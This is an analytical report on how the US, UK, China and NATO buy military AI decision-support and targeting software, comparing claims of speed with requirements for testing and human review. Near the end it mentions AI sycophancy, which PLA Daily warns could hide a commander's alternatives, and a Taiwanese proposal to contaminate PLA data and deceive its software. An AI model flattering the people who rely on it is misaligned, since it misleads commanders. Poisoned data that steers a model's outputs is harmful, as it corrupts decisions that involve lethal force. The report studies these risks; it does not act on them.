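Scale AI advertises that its agents can "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%". The figure appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on Defense One's website for an e-book that promises results from Thunderforge in the Pacific and European commands. The page gives no test design, sample size or comparison group, and neither DIU nor the commands appear to have published the test behind the figure.

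The claimed 36 percent cut in planning time is plausible. It would make a staff about 1.6 times as fast, far below the ratios from the sprints. The same cut would result if software instantly did 36 percent of the work and people did the rest at their usual pace. Readers could judge whether the plans were better only if DIU also published how many errors reviewers found in them and whether the 36 percent included the reviewers' time.

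The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has measured the benefit of Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, by the reduction in staff. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a team of 20 using the software did work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. This is a strong argument for the software, since an army can use the other 1,980 people elsewhere. But sensors and networks have also improved since 2003, so the software may not account for the whole reduction. A smaller team also has fewer people to notice a mistake, and if the 20 select as many targets as the 2,000 did, each person is responsible for a hundred times as many.

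The gains are uneven even within one service. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to Army intelligence, who said in November that automated target recognition had "really earned its place". He said it had taken a large burden off analysts who used to do the work by hand. But he said automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". AI could help analysts search and query data faster, but could not yet replace their judgment. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, described AI as augmentation and "not a replacement", and named personnel and logistics management among its uses.

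Neither official gave measurements. Because models have improved so quickly, Damchik's remark is better evidence of what Army intelligence had found usable than of what the newest models can do. But the difference he described is consistent with the difficulty of measuring decisions. Testers can show target-recognition software thousands of images of vehicles they have already identified and count its mistakes within hours. An analyst's judgment that an enemy brigade is preparing to withdraw may take weeks to confirm, and even if the brigade stays, the analyst may have been right about its plans at the time.

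## What did Britain ask suppliers to build?

In August 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence invited companies to compete for places on a framework for AI that would help the British Army decide what to strike. A framework is a list of approved suppliers who can bid for individual orders. The ministry described much of what it wanted in terms of speed, but it did not mention speed, accuracy, testing or human review in the first-stage criteria it published. Separate rules on dependable AI cover testing and review, but they bind the ministry's own staff and apply to suppliers only through a contract.

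### From "tempo dominance" to Asgard

The ministry published *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* in June 2025. Three external reviewers led the work: former NATO secretary general Lord Robertson, General Sir Richard Barrons and foreign policy expert Fiona Hill. They wrote that military power now comes from networks of crewed and uncrewed systems, with "military systems making decisions at machine-speed". The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations.

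In Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025), Grace Cassy called the idea behind the review "tempo dominance", the maxim that "the side that learns and adapts fastest, wins". The maxim is mainly about changing equipment and methods quickly, and Cassy's main example was procurement. The ministry took an average of 6.5 years to buy anything worth more than £20 million, and the review proposed buying software and drones in three months. Cassy also called for "an end to over-specification". Shorter specifications leave suppliers free to offer something new, but they give the ministry fewer grounds for rejecting a poor product.

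Ministers also wanted faster strikes. A few days before the review appeared, the ministry announced a Digital Targeting Web costing more than £1 billion (*UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*). The web would connect the armed services' sensors and weapons so that decisions about targets could be "made and executed faster". In a hypothetical example from POST (2026), the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, a warship detects drones heading for an island base and shoots down some of them. Its data go automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a jet to attack the rest.

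Asgard is the Army's part of the web. *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* (Rozouvan, 2025) describes AI that takes reports from any sensor, including a soldier's eyes, identifies and prioritises targets, and suggests weapons to destroy them. The Army lists the steps as sense, identify, weapon, decide and effect. So the officer decides after the software has identified a target and proposed a weapon, and has to check both.

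The Army's claims for Asgard are mostly about time. The ministry's July 2025 press release, *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, quotes General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, as saying, "What took hours, now takes minutes." He had told a conference in June that the brigade using Asgard in Estonia could act "ten times faster and ten times further" than a year before, according to Army Technology's *Next UK ASGARD iteration test due to take place in Q2 2026*. Neither statement separates the time saved by faster networks from the time saved by shorter checks. The press release also reports better precision in the Estonian trial but gives no figure.

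The ministry also promised to increase the Army's lethality tenfold over ten years, and Walker said Asgard "helps double" lethality. The press release gives no unit or starting figure for lethality. If the Army means targets destroyed per day, it could achieve much of the increase by buying more drones and missiles, without making any decision faster. A count of strikes would also rise when soldiers hit a decoy.

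Asgard had reached the prototype stage before the review came out, so the review cannot have been its origin. Army Technology traces the project to discussions in July 2024, and the ministry announced it that October, awarded contracts in January 2025 and sent a prototype to Estonia four months later. The review did place the project in a larger plan. The ministry explained the project by pointing to the war in Ukraine, where it believed that finding and attacking targets quickly and in large numbers had stopped a Russian encirclement. An army that had drawn this lesson would probably have wanted something like Asgard even if no one had spoken of tempo dominance.

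### Five lots and no time limit

The Ministry of Defence's tender notice, *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework* (2025), describes the framework as the main way of delivering Asgard. It covers the "Decide" part of a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and seeks "operational decision-support and decision-making software". Taken literally, "decision-making software" makes decisions itself. The phrase may only be loose drafting, since POST describes the Targeting Web as a decision-support system for human operators.

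The ministry divided the work into five lots:

- Data Integration connects sources of data, checks the data and records where they came from.
- Accelerators covers the development and running of AI models, including ready-trained models and automated workflows.
- Applications covers platforms for building, releasing and monitoring software, with a focus on "fast delivery, scalability, and continuous innovation".
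- Edge Storage and Compute puts computers near the fighting, so that units can process data with little delay when their connections fail.
- Services provides training, technical advice and trials of new ideas.

The Accelerators lot focuses on "reducing time-to-insight and improving operational efficiency". Time-to-insight is a term from business software for the time between receiving data and learning something useful from them. The notice gives no figure for it and doesn't specify when timing starts or stops, or what counts as an insight. If software reports in five seconds that a column of vehicles is a tank company, and an analyst finds ten minutes later that they are farm machines, the supplier could claim a time-to-insight of five seconds, while the ministry could reasonably argue that it was more than ten minutes.

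Some of the other work described in the notice could make decisions better as well as faster. Data Integration should supply "trusted datasets", and a record of where data came from would help an investigator trace a mistaken strike back to a bad report. Officials could also use the Services lot to try out a tool before buying it widely. The notice shows a clear preference for speed, but contains no target as precise as DARPA's goal of judging plans 100,000 times faster than real time.

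### How officials scored the bidders

Companies first had to pass a selection stage. The notice gives the weight of every scored question:

| Section | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Technical and professional ability | Relevant experience and contract examples | 20% |
| Technical and professional ability | Supply chain | 10% |
| Technical and professional ability | Product authenticity and maturity, first question | 10% |
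| Technical and professional ability | Product authenticity and maturity, second question | 10% |
| Technical and professional ability | Open and modular architecture | 10% |
| Additional questions | Collaboration | 10% |
| Additional questions | Scalability | 10% |
| Additional questions | Land Industrial Strategy | 10% |
| Additional questions | Commitment to research and development | 10% |

None of the nine criteria mentions testing, assurance or human review. None mentions speed either, so the table is not evidence that Britain rewarded fast software over careful software. The criteria mostly reward established suppliers with working products that can grow and work with other companies' products. A company with no relevant contracts could score at most 80 percent, however well it had tested its software.

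The two questions on product maturity, together worth 20 percent, may have given some credit for testing. An assessor could reasonably ask for test results as proof of maturity, but could also accept a list of customers. The ministry also required winners to hold cybersecurity and quality management certificates before it awarded a contract. A quality certificate shows that a company works in an orderly way, but not how often its software mistakes civilian vehicles for weapons.

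The ministry planned to take about 42 bidders to a second stage, with 14 places for Accelerators and seven for each of the other lots. It would score them on three technical questions, a question on social value, a 30-minute presentation and a financial assessment. The notice doesn't give the technical questions, which differed between lots, and any of them could have concerned accuracy or human review.

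The orders that follow matter even more. For each one, officials may give the companies in a lot a problem and score their answers. The notice guarantees only that every such competition will include a financial and a social value component. Officials may add a test of accuracy, but the framework doesn't require one.

### Twenty-six contracts worth a pound each

The Ministry of Defence (2026) named 26 suppliers in January 2026, six of which won places in two lots. The 26 include the weapons companies Anduril, Helsing, Leonardo and QinetiQ, large firms such as BT, Oracle and Deloitte, and smaller AI specialists such as Faculty and Mind Foundry. The award notice values each contract at £1, so a place allowed a company to compete for work but did not guarantee it any.

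The ministry said it could spend at most £180 million through the framework in the first four years, and stressed that this was not a commitment. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) gives a figure of £900 million. That would be the total if each of the five lots had its own £180 million, but the tender notice allows the lots to share the same money.

An earlier Asgard contract shows how little the public may learn about individual orders. In November 2025 the ministry announced in *BATTLEFIELD INFORMATION SYSTEM* (2025) that it would pay the software company CGI about £1.6 million, without competition, for work under the reference "ASGARD DECIDE". CGI had four months to meet "Key User Requirements" for software that passes target information and fire orders to a newly bought weapon. Officials blacked out the name of the software platform, and the notice does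 not list the requirements, so it does not show whether CGI had to meet a time limit, an error rate or both.

The ministry gave several reasons for choosing CGI without a competition. One was urgency, because deployed personnel faced a threat to their lives. Another was that separate software would force soldiers to work with two systems at once and increase their "cognitive burden". Officials had therefore considered the software's users, but this concern appears in their legal case for the choice, not in a published requirement.

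### The rules on dependable AI

The ministry's rules apply even if a tender omits them. They are in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually known as JSP 936. It explicitly covers decision-support tools, including those that develop courses of action. The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice.

A project team must define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, set performance targets for those conditions and show that the system meets them. The more harm a failure could do, the stronger the evidence has to be. Testers must include conditions at the edge of the intended range and realistic unusual cases, and must show that the system behaves safely outside that range. If AI takes over a task from people, the team must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. The tender sets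 no error limit. If the Army allowed its analysts to misidentify 4 vehicles in 100, for example, the team could use that figure as a starting point for one.

Updates need fresh tests of both old and new behaviour. If a supplier retrains a model to recognise a new Russian drone, for example, testers have to check that it still recognises the tanks it could identify before. The directive sets no deadline for these tests, whereas the US prefers to put new models into use within 30 days of their release.

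Teams must also give each use of AI one of five ethical risk ratings. The organisation running the project deals with minor and moderate risks, while major risks go to a defence-wide committee. Severe and critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, the ministry must safely halt development or use until it can manage the risk. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable limits must be taken out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

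The directive is weaker on human review than on testing. For every agreed use, the team must set out where people are involved and who is accountable. But when AI supports an important or risky decision, an expert "should" carry out additional checks on its output, which makes them recommended rather than compulsory. The directive sets no minimum time for these checks. A single minimum for every system the ministry owns would be hard to write, since a missile defence crew may have seconds and a planning staff may have days, but a project team could set one for its own tool.

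British teams may depart from requirements in the directive that they cannot meet, as long as they assess and manage the added risk. A cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development, and tells staff to plan a route to full compliance. This is a looser standard than the word "must" suggests, but Hegseth's memorandum does not require even a risk assessment for waivers by the Barrier Removal Board.

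The directive applies to the ministry's staff, who must require suppliers to show that they can deliver AI dependable enough for its purpose. CSIS found that the duties to monitor performance and to keep assuring modified models had not yet become concrete contract terms. If an order doesn't mention retesting, the ministry's team must still ensure that it happens, but may have to pay the supplier extra for the necessary data and access.

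CSIS also describes an AI Model Arena, where the ministry tests models in realistic missions with varied inputs and hostile interference. The arena is still a pilot, and there is no defined process for using its results to monitor systems in service. In April 2026, the ministry opened a fast track for buying software and AI within three months. If a tool needs four months of tests, officials will have to sign the contract before they see the results, and the tests will protect the ministry only if officials can still refuse delivery.

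The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's hub for AI work, published a handbook in 2026 that indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to design, document and assure AI, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examined the directive's requirements and still found practical challenges in implementing them.

The ministry also buys help with assurance separately. In December 2025 it announced *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025), a set of five contracts worth £17.5 million in total for the Defence AI Centre's programmes. Deloitte won the contract for AI assurance. The notice lists price as the award criterion and gives no separate value for Deloitte's contract. It doesn't show that Deloitte will examine any Asgard software. Since Deloitte is also one of the 26 suppliers on the Asgard framework, the ministry would need a different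 company to check anything Deloitte helped to build.

### A web without an end state

Suppliers to the Targeting Web also lack a definition of the finished product. WiredGov's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* (2025), an extract from an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, concludes that the web is "neither a project nor a programme" and so has no end state or discrete outcomes. Officials told companies that the objective was to increase the "scale, pace and precision" of targeting by 2030. The review had recommended delivering a web in 2027, but the analysis found it unclear what would count as delivery.

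Leaving the end open makes sense because enemies change their jamming and drones every few months, and a specification that officials froze in 2025 could be useless by 2027. According to the analysis, this is true, but a flexible programme can still have numerical measures. For instance, the Army could change its software every month and keep reporting the share of targets it identified correctly.

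Without such measures for the whole web, the ministry can hold each supplier only to the terms of its own order, and the web can fail even if every supplier meets those terms. Suppose the Army wants to go from detecting a rocket launcher to firing at it within five minutes. Four suppliers each provide one piece of software, and each contract allows one minute. If each takes the full minute, the officer has one minute left to check the target. If the check takes three minutes, the Army will either miss its limit or shorten the check, even though no supplier has broken a contract. The ministry could avoid this by reserving three minutes for the officer and allowing each supplier 30 seconds. But someone has to be responsible for the whole five minutes, which is difficult if the web is not a programme.

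The ministry has nevertheless increased the funding. In *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June, it allocated £1.8 billion over four years to the Targeting Web, and £5.5 billion to the Digital Backbone, the networks and data services the web runs on. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, reports that marines had tested a first version of the web in Norway, and that hundreds of soldiers used it with Asgard in an exercise in May 2026. The ministry expects the web to let Britain strike "faster and with greater effect than its adversaries", but officials would need to know how fast those adversaries are to check this. The government that published the plan has since left office, according to a label on the plan's official web page, so its successor may change the sums.

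Other parts of the plan mention quality too. The ministry set aside £80 million for AI applications that help Army commanders make "faster and better decisions". It gave £100 million to Taskforce RAID, which is to deliver military AI in sprints of six to nine months. One of the taskforce's jobs is to process intelligence quickly but "with a high degree of assurance". It reports directly to the head of the armed forces and has "permissions and operating freedoms" to keep up with the technology. The plan doesn't list these freedoms, which may cover only hiring and contracts or may extend to the rules on testing. The ministry also promised clear policy frameworks for dependable AI and its responsible use, so it did not present speed as a reason to abandon either.

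### Project Strong and the words "human-controlled"

A much smaller contract mentions human control directly. On 4 June 2026 the ministry announced Project Strong, a prototype that would combine intelligence on one platform and generate courses of action. Dunlop (2026) reports that, according to the notice, the prototype would also support "rapid, human-controlled deployment of authorised effects" in the cyber, information and supply-chain domains. An effect here could be an attack on a computer network or a message meant to influence an opponent.

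The tender for the Asgard framework contains no equivalent of "human-controlled" or "authorised". If both words reached the contract for Project Strong, the supplier could not properly deliver software that launched a cyberattack on its own. But both words can be read loosely. An officer who studies one proposed attack for ten minutes controls it, but a supplier might argue that an officer who approves 200 attacks with one click also controls them. "Authorised" could mean that a commander approved this attack today or approved a class of attacks last month. The word "rapid" favours the quicker interpretation in both cases.

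The comparison with Asgard also has limits. The ministry awarded Project Strong directly to the company Defence Holdings, as a three-month contract worth just under £227,000. Officials described it as a minimum level of experimentation that commits them to nothing further. A notice for one prototype can describe how people will use it, while a framework notice has to cover everything from data storage to training. The wording shows that the ministry can write human control into a procurement notice, but not that it takes more care over Project Strong than over Asgard.

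### The critics and the ministry's reply

Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, objects to the whole approach. In *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system* (2026), it argues that faster targeting "significantly erodes human oversight and accountability" and will inevitably kill more civilians, and that AI remains prone to error and bias. In an earlier article, *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, it conceded that Asgard might find tanks on an open plain during an exercise, but said that most wars are fought in and around cities.

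The point about cities is strong because the Army's best-known figures come from an exercise in Estonia. JSP 936 would require new tests before the Army used Asgard somewhere very different, but the results may never be public. The evidence doesn't support the claim that more civilians will inevitably die. If software finds a target 20 minutes sooner and the officer spends ten of those minutes on a second check, the strike can be both faster and safer. But the published tender doesn't reserve any of the saved time for checking, so the outcome depends on orders and operating procedures that outsiders can't see.

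The ministry replies that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, and that systems which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". Drone Wars UK calls this "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The ministry argues in JSP 936 that compliance depends on how a system does its job, not on what the job is, so no single rule would suit every system. That is a fair reason for not fixing one level of involvement in a general policy, but it means that what the policy requires of each system depends on the statement its team must write about where people are involved and who is accountable. If the ministry published that statement for Asgard, with the sensitive details removed, outsiders could judge whether the officer in the "decide" step has enough time to say no.

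## What do Chinese military procurement documents ask for?

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals in 2023 and 2024. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found requests for software that merges sensor data, finds ships and submarines, predicts political events and helps commanders plan. The requests they quote give accuracy figures for security cameras, but none for software that supports a commander's decisions. Chinese military writers worry about AI's errors and insist that a human commander must decide.

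### Speed in Chinese doctrine

Chinese leaders divide the modernisation of the PLA into mechanisation (acquiring advanced machinery), "informatization" (connecting forces through networks and data) and "intelligentization" (using AI and related technologies). In intelligentized warfare, AI would analyse large amounts of data so that commanders could decide faster and strike more precisely.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) connects this aim with a doctrine called system destruction warfare, in which the PLA would try to paralyse an opponent by striking the communication networks, sensors and command posts that hold its forces together. A related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, involves using AI to help find the weak points.

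Under this doctrine, the purpose of speed is to disrupt the enemy's command. If an enemy headquarters moves every four hours and the PLA needs six hours to find it and fire, the missile will hit empty ground. If software cuts the six hours to one, the missile may hit the headquarters, and the enemy's battalions will then wait for orders that don't come. The PLA would gain time on its opponent even if its own later decisions were no faster. Boyd expected a similar effect from jamming an enemy's radio.

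Chinese military writers have made strong claims for AI and speed. In April 2020 an article in PLA Daily (2020), the official newspaper of the commission that runs the armed forces, predicted that whoever achieved dominance in machine intelligence would "control the battlefield". A year later, another writer in PLA Daily (2021) listed how long an OODA loop had taken in recent wars:

| War | Length of the cycle |
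|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost real time |

The United States led the fighting in the first four, so the list presents American speed as a reason for China to be faster. The list is weaker evidence for faster human decisions. The 2020 entry, for example, concerns drones that could both find and strike a target, which saves the time needed to pass data between units. The writer also called decisions based on a commander's experience alone "dull-witted and slow".

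More recently, Major General Zhu, who heads a PLA engineering university, called for algorithms that develop optimal plans and AI that automates decision-making in real time, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo to build an "intelligent military system". He also asked for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation", according to Varma's *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (2026).

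### How the researchers found the requests

Probasco and colleagues started with a larger collection of public procurement documents, including notices of intent to buy, requests for quotations and open tenders. They used keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out those related to AI. The model also translated the documents into English, and the researchers checked some of its output. They then read a large subset themselves, consulting the original Chinese, to find requests about command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

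The study defines "AI-related" broadly enough to include data collection and hardware that might support AI, so the 9,000 requests don't represent 9,000 AI systems. The collection contains no classified documents, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons in it. They did not count requests by task or technique because many were vague or covered several tasks, so the study can't be used to work out what share of Chinese requests set a time limit.

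The researchers also withheld references to individual requests, which are sensitive and no longer online. Readers see only selected phrases and have to contact the researchers to ask about the rest. The requests may therefore include conditions that are not quoted.

### What the PLA specified

The quoted requests say much more about what software should do than about how well it should do it.

| Subject | What the PLA asked for | Figure quoted |
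|---|---|---|
| Latency | Communications with "low response latency, and high reliability" to link reconnaissance and supporting fire | None |
| Data fusion | "automatic correlation of multi-source intelligence based on target location" | None |
| Prediction | Forecasts of "the future direction" of certain kinds of events | None |
| Planning | "programmatic planning" in response to major international and domestic events | None |
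| Control of aircraft | Simultaneous control over long distances | More than 80 aircraft, more than 200 miles |
| Vehicle tracking | Tracking in real time | At least 350 vehicles at once |
| Face recognition | Identification from the side of the face | Up to 97 percent accuracy |
| Camera errors | A limit on the "erroneous capture rate" | Less than 1 in 10 million |

The accuracy figures come from requests for surveillance equipment, most of it for guarding military bases. A 3 percent error rate at a gate used by 2,000 people a day would mean about 60 mistakes daily, and a guard could correct most of them by looking at a pass. The same rate would be far more serious in software that distinguishes warships from ferries, but none of the quoted targeting requests specifies an error rate.

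Some targeting requests probably did set quality standards. When Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether a request concerned targeting or general surveillance, they looked partly at its data quality requirements, which are usually higher for guiding weapons, but they don't quote those requirements. The PLA also buys tools for measuring performance. One request for software to detect deepfakes (fabricated images or videos of people) called for three benchmark datasets as well as four detection models. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) lists a contract for a system of indicators to verify how well a drone's sensors detect things.

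The targeting requests cover land, sea, air and space. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar data, combine radar and optical satellite images, detect camouflaged soldiers and calculate the orbits of satellites. Most of the requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, which are the early steps of the kill chain, and a few concerned assessing damage. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that software detects, so some of the space requests may have nothing to do with attack.

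None of the quoted requests requires a person to approve an attack. Most would not be expected to, because approval belongs between tracking a target and firing at it, and a program that recognises sonar echoes, for example, does neither. The omission matters more in the request to control 80 aircraft at once and in requests for technology that helps missiles tell targets from background clutter. One request for software that coordinates autonomous systems mentions "online feedback" on scheduling by a human or a software agent. This could let an operator correct the software, but it doesn't require the software to wait for the operator.

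### Small contracts and short deadlines

Many of the requests gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver, and most had relatively small budgets. McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The 2,090 notices that listed a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Britain's Project Strong was a purchase of similar size.

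Two of the awards were explicitly for decision support. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the PLA, won almost $167,000 to develop a "Multimodal Human-Machine Integrated Intelligent Decision Control System". The speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital won a contract for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System". The titles suggest that the software assists people, but they don't show who makes the final decision.

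Probasco and colleagues think many of the purchases are trials that the PLA expects will quickly show what works. Short deadlines make sense for trials, since a failed prototype costs little and nobody has to rely on it. But they suit some products better than others. Water temperature affects sonar and changes with the seasons, so a company that builds and tests submarine-detection software between March and August won't know how it performs in January. The PLA could still test the software later, but the requests don't show whether it does.

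The PLA continued to ask for such tools in 2025. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a system that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to translate documents, answer questions, and analyse flight paths and images. These requests show that the PLA wants to use commercial language models, but they do not show that its units trust the models' answers.

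### AI as a substitute for experienced officers

Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, a motive less prominent in American and British documents. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, describes war games and predictive models as the PLA's substitute for combat experience.

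The evidence for this motive comes mainly from other research on Chinese leaders' views of their officers. None of the quoted procurement requests mentions inexperienced users. In their conclusions, the researchers write more cautiously that the PLA "may be" particularly interested in AI for this reason.

Recent purges have worsened the shortage of experience. By January 2026, five of the six men Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone (Lim, 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). The defence ministry placed the last two under investigation that month, and they were the only remaining members with substantial operational experience. Their removal gives Xi more reason to want such software now, though it can't explain requests from 2023 and 2024.

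An army that wants a planning tool to make up for weak officers should set a stricter error limit than one that only wants speed, and it should test the tool with the officers who will use it. In DASH-2, about 30 percent of one company's plans were bad. If checkers missed one in five of those bad plans, about 8 percent of the approved plans would be bad. If inexperienced officers missed three in five, the figure would rise to about 20 percent. Bringing it back to 8 percent would require a tool that produced bad plans only 12.5 percent of the time.

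Planning software for the PLA would need a different standard of comparison from the one in DARPA's SCEPTER programme, which asked for software that matched human performance. Matching the PLA's own staff would achieve little if its leaders think those staff plan badly. Those leaders might also prefer to send more decisions up to a central headquarters, which could make each decision slower.

The quoted requests don't show which motive shaped them. A planning tool could save an able officer time or give a weak one better advice, and the PLA may want both. A limit on errors, a requirement to explain each recommendation or a trial with junior officers would suggest the second purpose, but Probasco and colleagues quote none of these for planning tools.

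Software meant to replace experience also depends on honest reports from the people it is meant to help. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. Planning software that used those reports would reproduce the exaggeration, while software that relies on sonar or satellite images would be much less affected. Lim doesn't show that false reports have reached any PLA model. But the Central Military Commission is also concerned about false reports, and warned against "fabricated training results" in disciplinary rules it issued at the end of 2025.

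### Doubts in the PLA's own newspaper

Chinese officers and defence researchers have doubted AI in command for years. A 2020 article in PLA Daily warned that several AI systems on one battlefield could interfere with each other and that false data could mislead them. It also argued that faster decisions would make striking first more tempting, the stability paradox that Watson later described.

CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* found that Chinese defence experts were worried about the PLA's data, technical standards, and testing and evaluation. These are doubts about the institution as well as the technology. An army that tests software poorly can't easily tell which suppliers' products are good.

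In June 2026, PLA Daily warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. The newspaper called it a "severe threat" that could confirm a commander's existing choice and hide the alternatives (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). The danger is greatest for an officer who consults the software because he doubts his own judgment, since he may mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion.

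PLA Daily was still publishing such warnings at the end of the year. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), published in November, argues that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain rather than removing it from command. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), a December article on the skills commanders need, credits algorithms with fast calculation and pattern recognition but reserves value judgments and final responsibility for people.

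Lim used keywords to count how often the newspaper takes this position. The number of articles that explicitly gave the commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number mentioning AI at all rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share grew from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. These figures measure how often a phrase appears. They can't show what officers privately think, because the newspaper prints only what the institution authorises.

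China takes a similar position abroad. Before the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, Xie Siqiang of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote in *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* (2026) that military AI must always remain under human control and within international rules. Xie warned that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgments. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi Jinping has also said AI must always remain under human control, but he was speaking about AI in general.

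Some evidence suggests that the principle affects practice. China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, and Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, described a "virtual commander" that researchers at China's National Defence University confined to a laboratory. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) quotes PLA Daily's position, in a New Year's Eve article, that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment". Neither the ban nor this position specifies how long a human commander must spend on a recommendation before accepting it.

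### How rivals justify each other's speed

American and Chinese writers each treat the other country's progress as a reason to hurry. Probasco and colleagues advise Washington that China's short deadlines "should further motivate U.S. leaders to support defense acquisition reform". Hegseth had described military AI as a race a month before their report appeared. But the report also recommends responsible adoption and talks with China about minimum technical standards for decision-support systems.

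Three to six months is fast for a major weapon but ordinary for a small software trial, and the US Air Force's DASH sprints give companies only two weeks. If American officials compare Chinese prototypes with their own largest programmes, they will overestimate China's lead in speed. Probasco and colleagues also have no information on how well the Chinese systems performed, so the requests are not evidence that China has the fast tools it asked for.

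Chinese writers use American experiments in the same way. In October 2026, China Military Online published *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*, an article on AI and command by two authors from the National Defence University. It opens with the fifth DASH sprint, translating "decision advantage" into Chinese as part of the sprint's name. It then discusses the Pentagon's Agent Network, Britain's Digital Targeting Web and a Japanese project to build an "AI staff officer", and concludes that a military can develop the command capabilities it needs only by keeping up with such developments. The article gives no accuracy results for the sprint, but it warns that as algorithms take over assessment, their speed will magnify the harm from mistakes. It calls for human re-checking and a traceable chain of responsibility.

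The 2020 article in PLA Daily explained this behaviour as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what seems safest for itself and both end up worse off. It argued that AI might not be reliable enough for war, but that no great power would dare to fall behind. If each side also bases its requirements on the other's ambitions, time limits can stop reflecting any military need. An American office might ask for a plan in 20 seconds because it has read that China wants one in 30, and a Chinese office might then ask for one in 10, although both armies still need hours to move their troops.

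The published requests don't prove that this has happened. None of the Chinese time limits that Probasco and colleagues quote refers to an American programme. The clearest American influence is on what the PLA wants to find, particularly submarines and satellites, where it believes the United States has an advantage.

A country can also respond to a faster rival by slowing or deceiving it. McFaul and Bresnick use the Chinese requests to argue for tighter limits on exports of American AI chips, which would slow the PLA's adoption of AI. In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, published in a Taiwanese navy journal, Zhang Zhiwei warns that the PLA's AI systems compress its decision cycle and could leave Taiwan's navy behind. Zhang recommends AI decision aids for Taiwanese commanders, but also contaminating the PLA's data and deceiving its software. If an opponent did that, a PLA requirement for low latency would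 only produce wrong answers faster, unless it also required tests with false data.

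## How do NATO and other militaries write speed into their plans?

NATO took six months to buy an AI system meant to speed up decisions in its headquarters. It now wants its staffs to turn information into decisions in less than half the time they need now. India's government says its air-defence network makes decisions faster than any other in the world, but gives no time limit for those decisions. Neither NATO nor India appears to have published a requirement that a supplier meet a time limit for decisions.

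### NATO's six-month purchase

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys much of the alliance's software, completed the purchase of Maven Smart System NATO from Palantir on 25 March 2025. The user is Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the software would improve "intelligence fusion and targeting", planning and awareness of the battlefield, and provide "accelerated decision-making". Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, said in Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed* that NATO bought Maven to bring in proven commercial AI that would "accelerate the decision-making cycle" and make operations more effective.

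NCIA called the purchase one of the fastest in NATO's history, with only six months between outlining the requirement and acquiring the system. It did not publish the requirement, and Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that NATO did not disclose the contract's value.

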